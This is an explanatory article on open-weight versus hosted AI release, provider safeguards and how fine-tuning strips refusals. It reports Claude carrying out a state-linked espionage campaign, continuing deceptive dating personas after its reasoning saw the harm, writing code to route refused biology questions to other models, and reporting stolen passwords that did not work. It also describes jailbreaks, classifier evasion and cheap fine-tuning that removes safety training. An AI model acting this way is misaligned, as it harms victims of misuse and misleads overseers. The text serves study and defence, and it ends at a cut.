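# Open or restricted release of advanced AI models: the misuse tradeoff and the removal of safety behaviour by fine-tuning

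## What does it mean to release an AI model openly or to restrict it?

To release an AI model is to make it available to people outside the organisation that trained it. Some developers publish the model as a file that anyone can download and run. Others keep it on their own computers and let people send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software use another. There are several arrangements in between, and a developer can move from one to another over time. The choice is contentious because these models are general-purpose, so a model that drafts contracts and finds bugs in programs can also help people commit fraud or write malicious code. How a developer releases a model largely determines who can use it and whether anyone can stop them afterwards.

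An AI model has several parts, and a developer can publish one of them while keeping the rest private. This is partly why it is too coarse to describe release as a choice between "open" and "closed" AI, as commentators often do.

### Source code, training data and weights

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write and can read. One program trains an AI model, and another, the inference code, runs the finished model. Training data are the examples the model learns from. For a large language model, they are an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains them as the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of small, interlinked processing units. A training algorithm repeatedly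 compares the network's output with the examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

An advanced model can have hundreds of billions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) in 36 layers, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has roughly 405 billion. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory needed just to load the Llama model as 810 gigabytes at the original two bytes per weight, or 405 gigabytes at one byte. That is a very large file, but people can copy it like any other.

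The weights are the part of a language model worth guarding, whereas in ordinary software it is the source code. The code that runs a language model is short and largely generic, since most leading models share one design, the transformer, and free tools such as PyTorch and Ollama run models from many developers. Having only this code is like having a spreadsheet with all the formulas and none of the figures. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and according to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Someone who already has the weights avoids that expense and work. They can also run or alter the model without the training data, which matter for rebuilding it or finding out where its behaviour came from.

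*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Users can then see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word. Users of a closed model see only the output text, which may have passed through other models and several rounds of processing.

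### Open-weight and open-source

Most people who call an AI model "open source" mean that they can download it. The term has a stricter meaning in software, and the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, tried to extend that meaning to AI with a definition announced on 28 October 2024. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the definition also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

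The Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to publish all their training data. If a developer cannot lawfully share part of a dataset, a full description is enough. Joe Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, reported that the definition was somewhat controversial and that the board spent much of a public session answering concerns about it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data are the source code of a neural network, because the data program it, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative responds, in its explanation of *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that sharing data raises legal and ethical problems that sharing code does not, so it asks for everything a developer can legally share.

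Schneier has a point when the aim is to study a model, because a description of a dataset cannot replace the dataset. But most of the famous models do not meet even the definition he finds too lax. Slides from a January 2025 session of the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, list Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the commercial models that fail it. According to Bengio and colleagues, Llama falls short because its licence restricts use and because Meta supplies the code for running the model but not the code for training it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) names the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, as one of the developers that do publish everything.

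Models with disclosed training data account for a shrinking share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025. The share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, when models that offered only weights overtook models that met the open-source standard for the first time. Downloads are a rough proxy for use because automated software repeatedly fetches some old models, though the team tried to filter that out.

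For questions of misuse, "open-weight" is the category that matters most. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that reproducing a model from scratch requires the data and the training code, but repurposing it requires only the weights. A developer that releases the weights can therefore lose all control over a model that is still well short of open source.

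### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first collect and clean the data, then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, typically by having it predict the next piece of text. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else this way. The resulting base model is awkward to use because it has learned to continue text rather than respond to people. It may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

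Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters approve of or that pass automatic checks, and penalises the others. Safety training is part of this stage and uses the same techniques to teach the model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a fraud. A reply that declines is called a refusal.

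A refusal is ordinary model output. As with a recipe or a sonnet, the model produces "I can't help with that" because its weights make those words probable after the request. Safety training changes these probabilities without adding a separate mechanism to check requests and block some of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. In its basic form it repeats one small step many times. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the answers in the examples a low probability. Each step computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in every weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

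$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the list of those responses and $\eta$ sets the step size. Pretraining uses the same update with different examples, and so does the part of safety training that uses sample answers. Anyone who has the weights can choose the next examples, and the formula has no term that protects what the model learned earlier.

Most fine-tuning is benign. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. It costs much less than pretraining, and Bengio and colleagues cite a reported figure of about $10,000 for one fine-tuning run at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Cheaper variants train only a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning can also override a model's safety training, and Solaiman and colleagues note that this can happen without malicious intent.

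### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Safety training changes a model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies its effects. Most of a commercial chatbot's other protections are not copied, because they are part of the larger system that the developer builds around the model it hosts. ChatGPT, for example, is a product built around OpenAI's models. Such a system can filter what users type and what the model returns, log activity, and flag suspicious patterns. The provider can also check customers' identities, limit how many requests they send, attach hidden marks to generated images or text, and close accounts.

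Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write malicious software. An input filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If not, the model may refuse. If it complies, an output filter may catch the answer, and if that fails too, the provider may later notice a pattern of misuse in its logs and ban the account. None of these layers is reliable alone, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past them at a high rate. But the provider has several layers and can quickly repair any of them for every user.

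Now suppose the same person runs a copy of the model on a private machine. Of all those layers only the refusal remains, and it sits in a file that the person can edit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, accept this directly: after release, they write, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. (They treat the filtering of dangerous material out of the training data separately, as a measure that acts before the weights exist.)

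Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, and they can add filters and monitoring like any other provider. But those safeguards apply only to people who use that host. A user who dislikes them can switch to another host or download the weights.

### The range of release options

The most widely used classification of release methods comes from Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews how developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 and sorts the methods into six levels of openness: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Greater openness lets outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly but makes it harder for the developer to control the risks. Solaiman treats gating, or admitting only approved users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with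 hosting or downloads.

The table adapts her gradient to the question of control. It leaves out staged release, in which a developer moves through the options over time. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The table also merges "downloadable" with "fully open", because publishing the data and training code as well does not change what the developer can do about copies of the weights. Hosted fine-tuning has its own row, as in a similar list by Bengio and colleagues.

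| Release option | What the user can do | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff use the model; outsiders cannot reach it and may not know that it exists | All use | Everything, including the decision to release |
| Selected partners | Chosen researchers, auditors or customers send requests to the hosted model, sometimes with deeper access by agreement | Who the partners are and what they ask | Access, partner by partner; the model and its filters |
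| Public hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms sends requests through an app or API, without reaching the weights | Accounts, requests and outputs, within the limits of its privacy terms | The model, for all users at once; filters, request limits and individual accounts |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customer supplies examples and uses an adapted model that the provider runs | The training examples as well as later use | All of the above, and each adapted model |
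| Approved download | Approved applicants run, study and fine-tune the model on their own machines | Who applied, but not what they do or whom they give copies to | Future approvals and, through the courts, breaches of the licence; not existing copies |
| Open weights | Anyone downloads, runs, changes and passes on the model | Download counts and modified versions that people choose to publish | Its own download page and future versions; not existing copies |

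The sharpest break in the table comes between hosted fine-tuning and approved download. Up to that point, the developer holds the only copy of the model and can reverse its decision to give access. Once others can download the model, the developer relies mostly on approval procedures and licence terms. Approval keeps out casual applicants, but Solaiman considers it unreliable as a technical barrier, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer cannot watch every approved user. Licence terms are also unreliable. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

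Hosted fine-tuning falls between open and restricted release. The provider keeps the weights and can inspect the training examples, but customers have much of the power of someone with a downloaded copy, because they can change the model's behaviour by the same kind of training.

The table describes what each arrangement permits, which can differ a good deal from what people can do in practice. Solaiman and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that a developer makes a component *available* by releasing it, but that it is *accessible* only to people with the resources, technical tools and skills to use it. They calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end processors at about $25,000 each, or around $200,000 before the cost of servers, and more at full precision. Very few people can therefore run the model at home, although anyone may download it. Renting machines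 reduces the initial expense, and smaller models can run on much less expensive hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller counterpart of the model above, runs on consumer devices with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Whether a model's weights are private is a poor guide to how many people can use it, for good or harmful purposes. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat interface reaches millions of people who could not set up an open-weight model, and some of them will have bad intentions.

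### Why the choice runs one way

A developer that restricts a model can still publish its weights later, but once the weights are public, it can no longer restrict that model. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason, and Özcan and colleagues say they come with "no undo button".

A developer that changes its mind about releasing a model openly can take the file down, and sites such as Hugging Face can remove copies that others have posted. Bengio and colleagues think this hinders casual users. A determined user will look for a copy elsewhere or already have one. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which those who find the flaw useful have no reason to do.

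Restriction is less secure than it seems, though, because weights can leak. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, first offered access to a hosted version in 2022, and according to Solaiman the weights were circulating 12 days later. Other developers can also train a "student" model to imitate a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. The student does not obtain the original weights, but it can acquire some of the original's abilities, and closing the developers' accounts afterwards does not remove them.

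Open release lets far more people use, examine and adapt a model, but the developer can no longer monitor for misuse or intervene when it happens. Restricted release lets the developer do both, but it leaves everyone else dependent on the developer's decisions, and anyone with permission to send the model requests could still misuse it.

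## How can a model be misused by someone who never sees its code or weights?

Anyone with an account can give a hosted model instructions in ordinary language, without access to its weights or source code. A fraudster can misuse the model by asking it for convincing emails, if it complies with the request.

Solaiman and colleagues note that people generated malicious code with early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Users of these early chatbots still had to carry out the advice themselves. A model can now also work as an agent, connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. Someone who misuses an agent can hand over much of the work to it.

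### Which requests get through

A request is easiest to refuse when its harmful purpose is obvious from the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes abuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One operator in Iran used Claude to build tools for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten of this operator's plainly malicious requests. That is a good rate for a safeguard in the weights, but one failure to refuse in every ten requests is still a lot when someone can keep asking. The refusal rate can also be lower when a model operates a computer instead of chatting. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some such tests, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

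The Iranian operator did better by dividing the project into small pieces of ordinary web development. Most of the work in a harmful project is harmless taken by itself. A fake login page is built much like a real one, and a surveillance system needs a database like any other large program. Sometimes the harm does not appear in the requests at all. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. To the model the job looked like an ordinary companion app, because the advertising and the payments were elsewhere. (In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's written reasoning did identify the harm, and the model carried on in character anyway.)

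A user can also lie about the purpose of a request. Companies hire security testers to attack their own networks, and a tester may send a model exactly the same request as a criminal. The model cannot check who is asking. If it refuses everyone, it hinders legitimate security work, as when closed models blocked Hugging Face's own investigation of a break-in.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that combined the false pretext with the divided project. In mid-September 2025, the company detected intruders using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

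The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms running defensive tests. Their software then gave Claude a series of small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People intervened mostly to approve important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It also found that Claude had reported obtaining passwords that did not work and had presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

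Anthropic says it eventually detected the campaign from the sustained activity, not from any single request. Staff spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified the authorities and the affected organisations where they thought it appropriate. Afterwards the company improved its filters for cyberattacks.

Outsiders cannot verify most of this, because Anthropic named no victims, gave no evidence for the attribution, and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. It later published such traces for several cases in its 2026 report. The estimate of 80 to 90% comes from Anthropic's own analysis of the number and rate of requests. Anthropic also says it could see only what happened on Claude. If the group did other work by hand or with other models, Claude's share of the whole operation was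 smaller.

### The biology cases of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These cases are much less clear-cut than the espionage, because the users were working scientists and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In May 2026, a filter for dangerous biology blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The filter appeared to have blocked every related exchange, but the application named a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude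 from countries where the company does not offer it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays the platform used, and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

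In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judges that the uplift, or improvement over what the researcher could have done without the model, was limited and mostly clerical.

In about an hour, a stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a whole grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters did not stop it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Claude's help was also largely unimpeded in the last two cases, which concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic designed its biology filter to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were specialists working on new compounds that might become medicines. The company banned their accounts for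 evading its regional restrictions.

Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries and specific techniques because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The precaution is reasonable, but it means outside biologists cannot judge how dangerous the research was or how much Claude contributed to it. Press reports have made the disclosure sound more alarming than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day review. According to Anthropic's own text, most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science.

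Anthropic has its own interests in this. WDBO, a Florida radio station, points out that the company was planning a stock market listing and published the cases two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. Reports of misuse embarrass a company, but they also support Anthropic's argument that providers should keep control of powerful models. These interests don't make the cases false. The cases are best read as good evidence that such use occurs but weak evidence of how common or harmful it is, because Anthropic chose the most notable of those it had caught.

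### What a provider can do

The provider in these cases had several ways to respond that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. These safeguards differ considerably in how well they work and in who is harmed by their mistakes.

To filter text, the provider uses a classifier, a model that scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

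Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cut both costs by checking in two stages. A very cheap detector reads the main model's internal activity while it writes each answer. The detector passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here $z_{\text{probe}}$ is the score from the cheap detector and $z_{\text{classifier}}$ the score from the second stage. A high final score blocks the exchange. The team tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, or one in 2,000. Some of those refusals must have been correct, so the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked was even lower. But the new design explains less of the fall from 0.38% than it seems to, because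 the team also rebuilt the older type of filter for comparison, and it refused only 0.073%.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged most often. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, but people whose work involves such questions are far more likely to trigger a filter meant for weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that the low-compute detector flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

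Anthropic tested the filters by inviting people to break them. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a field. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system, they found one serious weakness and no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Testing of the older filters had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The new system's rate appears much lower, but one weakness is too few to establish it. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four weaknesses on average, and if the attempts were independent, there was about a one in nine chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

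A jailbreak that gets past the filter can also make the model noticeably worse. When the team applied two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 on a test of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The team warns that attackers can probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

All these figures come from the developer and cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There is no reason to expect equally good results for fraud or hacking, where harmful requests look more like ordinary ones. Results across the industry are worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

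A provider can detect a project divided into harmless pieces by looking at everything an account does, and at groups of accounts that seem to belong together. This is how the espionage campaign came to light, but detection often comes late. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all, because the group hid its aims and spread the work over many sessions. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

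To link requests, a provider must also keep records of what customers ask, and some business customers pay for arrangements in which it keeps none. In the chikungunya case, covert users reached Claude through such arrangements. Anthropic concludes that it must retain at least some data to identify misuse in biology. Retention is a real drawback for a hospital or a law firm with confidential material.

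When the text of a request does not reveal whether it is dangerous, the provider can check who sent it. Anthropic's usage policy forbids the creation of malicious software, but security professionals can apply for adjusted access through a verification programme. Anthropic now thinks that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities, and it does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. Ordinary identity checks are weaker, and many of the users in the 2026 report came from countries that Anthropic blocks and got in through resellers, false identities or stolen credentials. Stricter checks would also shut out some legitimate users, most likely those without a recognised institution behind them.

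**Banning accounts.** Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. The January edition of the same page (Anthropic, 2026) gave 1.45 million for the previous six months. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, and one reseller can open thousands of accounts, so the almost eightfold rise in bans does not show that misuse rose as much. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about one appeal in ten. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because some people who lose an account unfairly will not appeal.

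Banning a user cannot disable a system they have already built with the model's help. A subscriber in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the account and stopped the design work, but acknowledges that the ban did not affect the system in use.

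**Repairing weaknesses.** When testers found ways around the older filters, Anthropic could apply better ones to every user of a model, including the attackers. After the weapons cases, it similarly introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development. Quick repair is probably the provider's most underrated advantage, since attackers will always find some weakness and quick repair limits how long it stays useful to them.

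### Does keeping a model closed help?

People misuse closed models too, but several of the cases suggest that provider-side safeguards reduce the amount or severity of that misuse. This counts against the common argument that closing models achieves nothing. The bird flu researcher got clerical help from weak models instead of expert help from strong ones. GTG-1002 lost its accounts within days of discovery, and its victims received warnings. If someone had run the same campaign on a private copy of an open-weight model, there would have been no provider to notice it.

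But users can sometimes get around these safeguards by switching providers. The chikungunya platform returned within days and sent its refused questions to a competitor. If another model of similar ability will answer, a refusal does little more than delay the user, so the effect of one provider's safeguards depends partly on which models others have released. Nobody has measured how much harm these safeguards prevent overall, which would require knowing what the banned users would have done otherwise.

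A tally of published misuse cases will make hosted models look worse, relative to downloadable ones, than they are. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could detect the biology cases in its 2026 report partly because it runs the models itself. Misuse of a downloaded model leaves no comparable record.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself make the model safe. The intruders of 2025 and the weapons engineers in Yemen used Claude through accounts and never had its weights. Secrecy prevents outsiders from editing the model directly (though a customer with hosted fine-tuning may not need the weights for that), and it lets the provider monitor use and intervene. But it does nothing about harmful requests unless the provider actually does so. A hosted model with no filters, no records and no one looking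 for abuse would be easier to misuse than the cases above suggest, even if its weights were well guarded.

### If someone takes the weights

If someone stole a hosted model's weights, the provider would lose control over the stolen copy, much as it would after an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, and that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that give developers reasons to be careful. Unlike an open release, theft would bring none of the usual benefits of openness, because the public would not have the copy, and the developer might not even know about the theft.

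As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. It is unclear whether this reflects good security. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and their own insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some improvements quickly if they coordinated, but securing buildings and the supply of hardware would probably take years.

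Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a slower way to gain some of the same abilities. Anthropic says that between February and September 2026 it disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, which used networks of fake accounts. In Anthropic's own experiments, models trained on a leading model's answers became better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, and the leading model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this danger, since the laboratories are its competitors.

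## How easily does fine-tuning remove refusals?

Someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, so they don't need to find prompts that get around them. For the models researchers have tested, this takes a small set of examples and very little money. Companies that fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can also weaken its refusals unintentionally, though the evidence on how often this happens is much less consistent.

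### The experiments of 2023

In the founding study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models whose developers had given them extensive safety training. The models were Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had released with open weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI's customers could fine-tune by uploading examples.

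The team measured the effect with 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4, a stronger model, rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers were rated 5.

The team tried three kinds of training data. Openly harmful data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. Identity-changing data contained nothing harmful but trained the model to adopt a new persona that puts obedience first. Ordinary data came from public collections that developers use to make models more helpful. Of these, Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct concerns images.

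| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-changing examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Ordinary: Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Ordinary: Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
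| Ordinary: LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

(The starting rates differ because each kind of data came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of compliance with harmful requests made it comply with such requests generally, and cost less than $0.20. The developers' safety training had used thousands or even millions of examples. The 330 test requests were separate from the training examples, so the model was not just repeating answers it had memorised.

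Ordinary data causes smaller changes, but they are in some ways more surprising, because this part of the experiment imitated customers who did not want to remove any safety behaviour. For Llama, the team followed the officially recommended settings. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the top harm rating to nearly a third of the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into an educational chatbot for high school students, trusts the original safety training without testing it again, and ends up offering teenagers a model that is less safe than the original. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety worsened most.

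Llama 2-Chat 7B was a small model even in 2023, and fine-tuning might have removed fewer refusals from a larger one. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) tested the largest version, which was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. The fine-tuning used one graphics processor (GPU) and cost less than $200, including the generation of training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused five (0.6%). Refusals also became rare for a further 103 requests about copyright, a subject the training data did not cover.

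The altered model seemed as capable as before. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on an exam covering many academic subjects, and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense text completion. These differences are too small to mean much, but they rule out a large loss on these tests. Lermen and colleagues did not release the altered weights, the training data or the exact method. They also noted that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety work in detail but did not discuss the possibility that someone might undo it by fine-tuning the model.

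The cost has since fallen. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Standard techniques removed it from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on a single processor for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version for less than $0.50. These figures cover only computing, so the drop from Lermen's $200 budget is smaller than it looks, and even $200 would have deterred almost nobody.

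### Why larger models have more to lose

A refusal rate alone does not show how dangerous a model becomes without its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried to measure this directly in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

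The most direct test would put realistic questions about weapons to the model and have experts mark the answers. No such test exists in public, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measured two things separately and multiplied them:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy is the score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The test's questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them, and the test can estimate a model's knowledge with or without its safeguards.

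The team tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, although Llama 3.3 70B complied considerably more often. After the team removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Removing them hardly changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The safety gap therefore widened as the models grew. The team found the same pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

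By rough arithmetic, the smallest model would score about 0.03 at 5% compliance and the largest about 0.04. At 95%, they would score 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tests only the versions with safeguards would find the two models almost equally harmless and miss the difference that appears once someone removes the refusals. When the toolkit appeared in July 2025, its authors had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models without refusals, though OpenAI did so with gpt-oss the following month.

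The measure is crude, and it probably understates how quickly the gap grows. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would score about 25%. A standard correction for guessing turns 55% into 40% and 85% into 80%, so the largest model scores twice as high as the smallest instead of about one and a half times as high. The measure is also biased in the other direction, because picking the right option is much easier than guiding someone through a difficult procedure, and a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones that stand in for them. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that two families of models are too few to establish a general rule.

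Their results complicate the claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities untouched. On 100 harmless free-response trivia questions, a judge model typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals'. The multiple-choice tests, which were similar to those Lermen and colleagues relied on, did not reveal this loss. The drop was smaller in the larger models, though, and a technique that edits the weights without further training caused no noticeable drop.

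### What a refusal rate leaves out

A worked example makes the relation between refusals and ability easier to see. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real model. Suppose people send a model 1,000 harmful requests. It refuses 98% of them before someone alters it and 2% afterwards, so it answers 20 requests at first and 980 later. Only some of those answers will be competent, meaning correct and complete enough to help with the task. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $c$ the share of answers that are competent, then:

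$$\text{useful harmful answers} = 1000 \times (1 - r) \times c$$

| Share of answers that are competent | Useful answers before | Useful answers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 294 | 288 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The number of useful answers rises 49-fold in both rows, so reporting only that multiple would hide the difference between the weak model and the strong one. Removing refusals adds 30 times as many useful answers for the model that is 30 times as competent. The harm grows in proportion to what the model can do, so a technique that posed little risk on a 2023 chatbot could pose a serious one on a much stronger model.

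The example assumes that fine-tuning does not change competence. If competence fell from 30% to 20%, roughly in line with the losses that Dombrowski and colleagues saw on trivia, the altered model would give 196 useful answers instead of 294, still far more than six. The example also counts each request once, while a real user can rephrase a question or ask it again.

Refusal rates do not measure whether a model's answers are accurate or useful to an attacker. Some altered models give answers that sound dangerous but are wrong. How useful a correct answer is depends on what the attacker already knows, since an expert may learn nothing new from it and a novice may not be able to follow it. Even a useful answer is usually not enough to cause harm, because most serious crimes also require materials, practical skill, time and luck. The studies in this section measure how much it takes to stop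 a model from refusing, and none of them shows that anyone was hurt as a result.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

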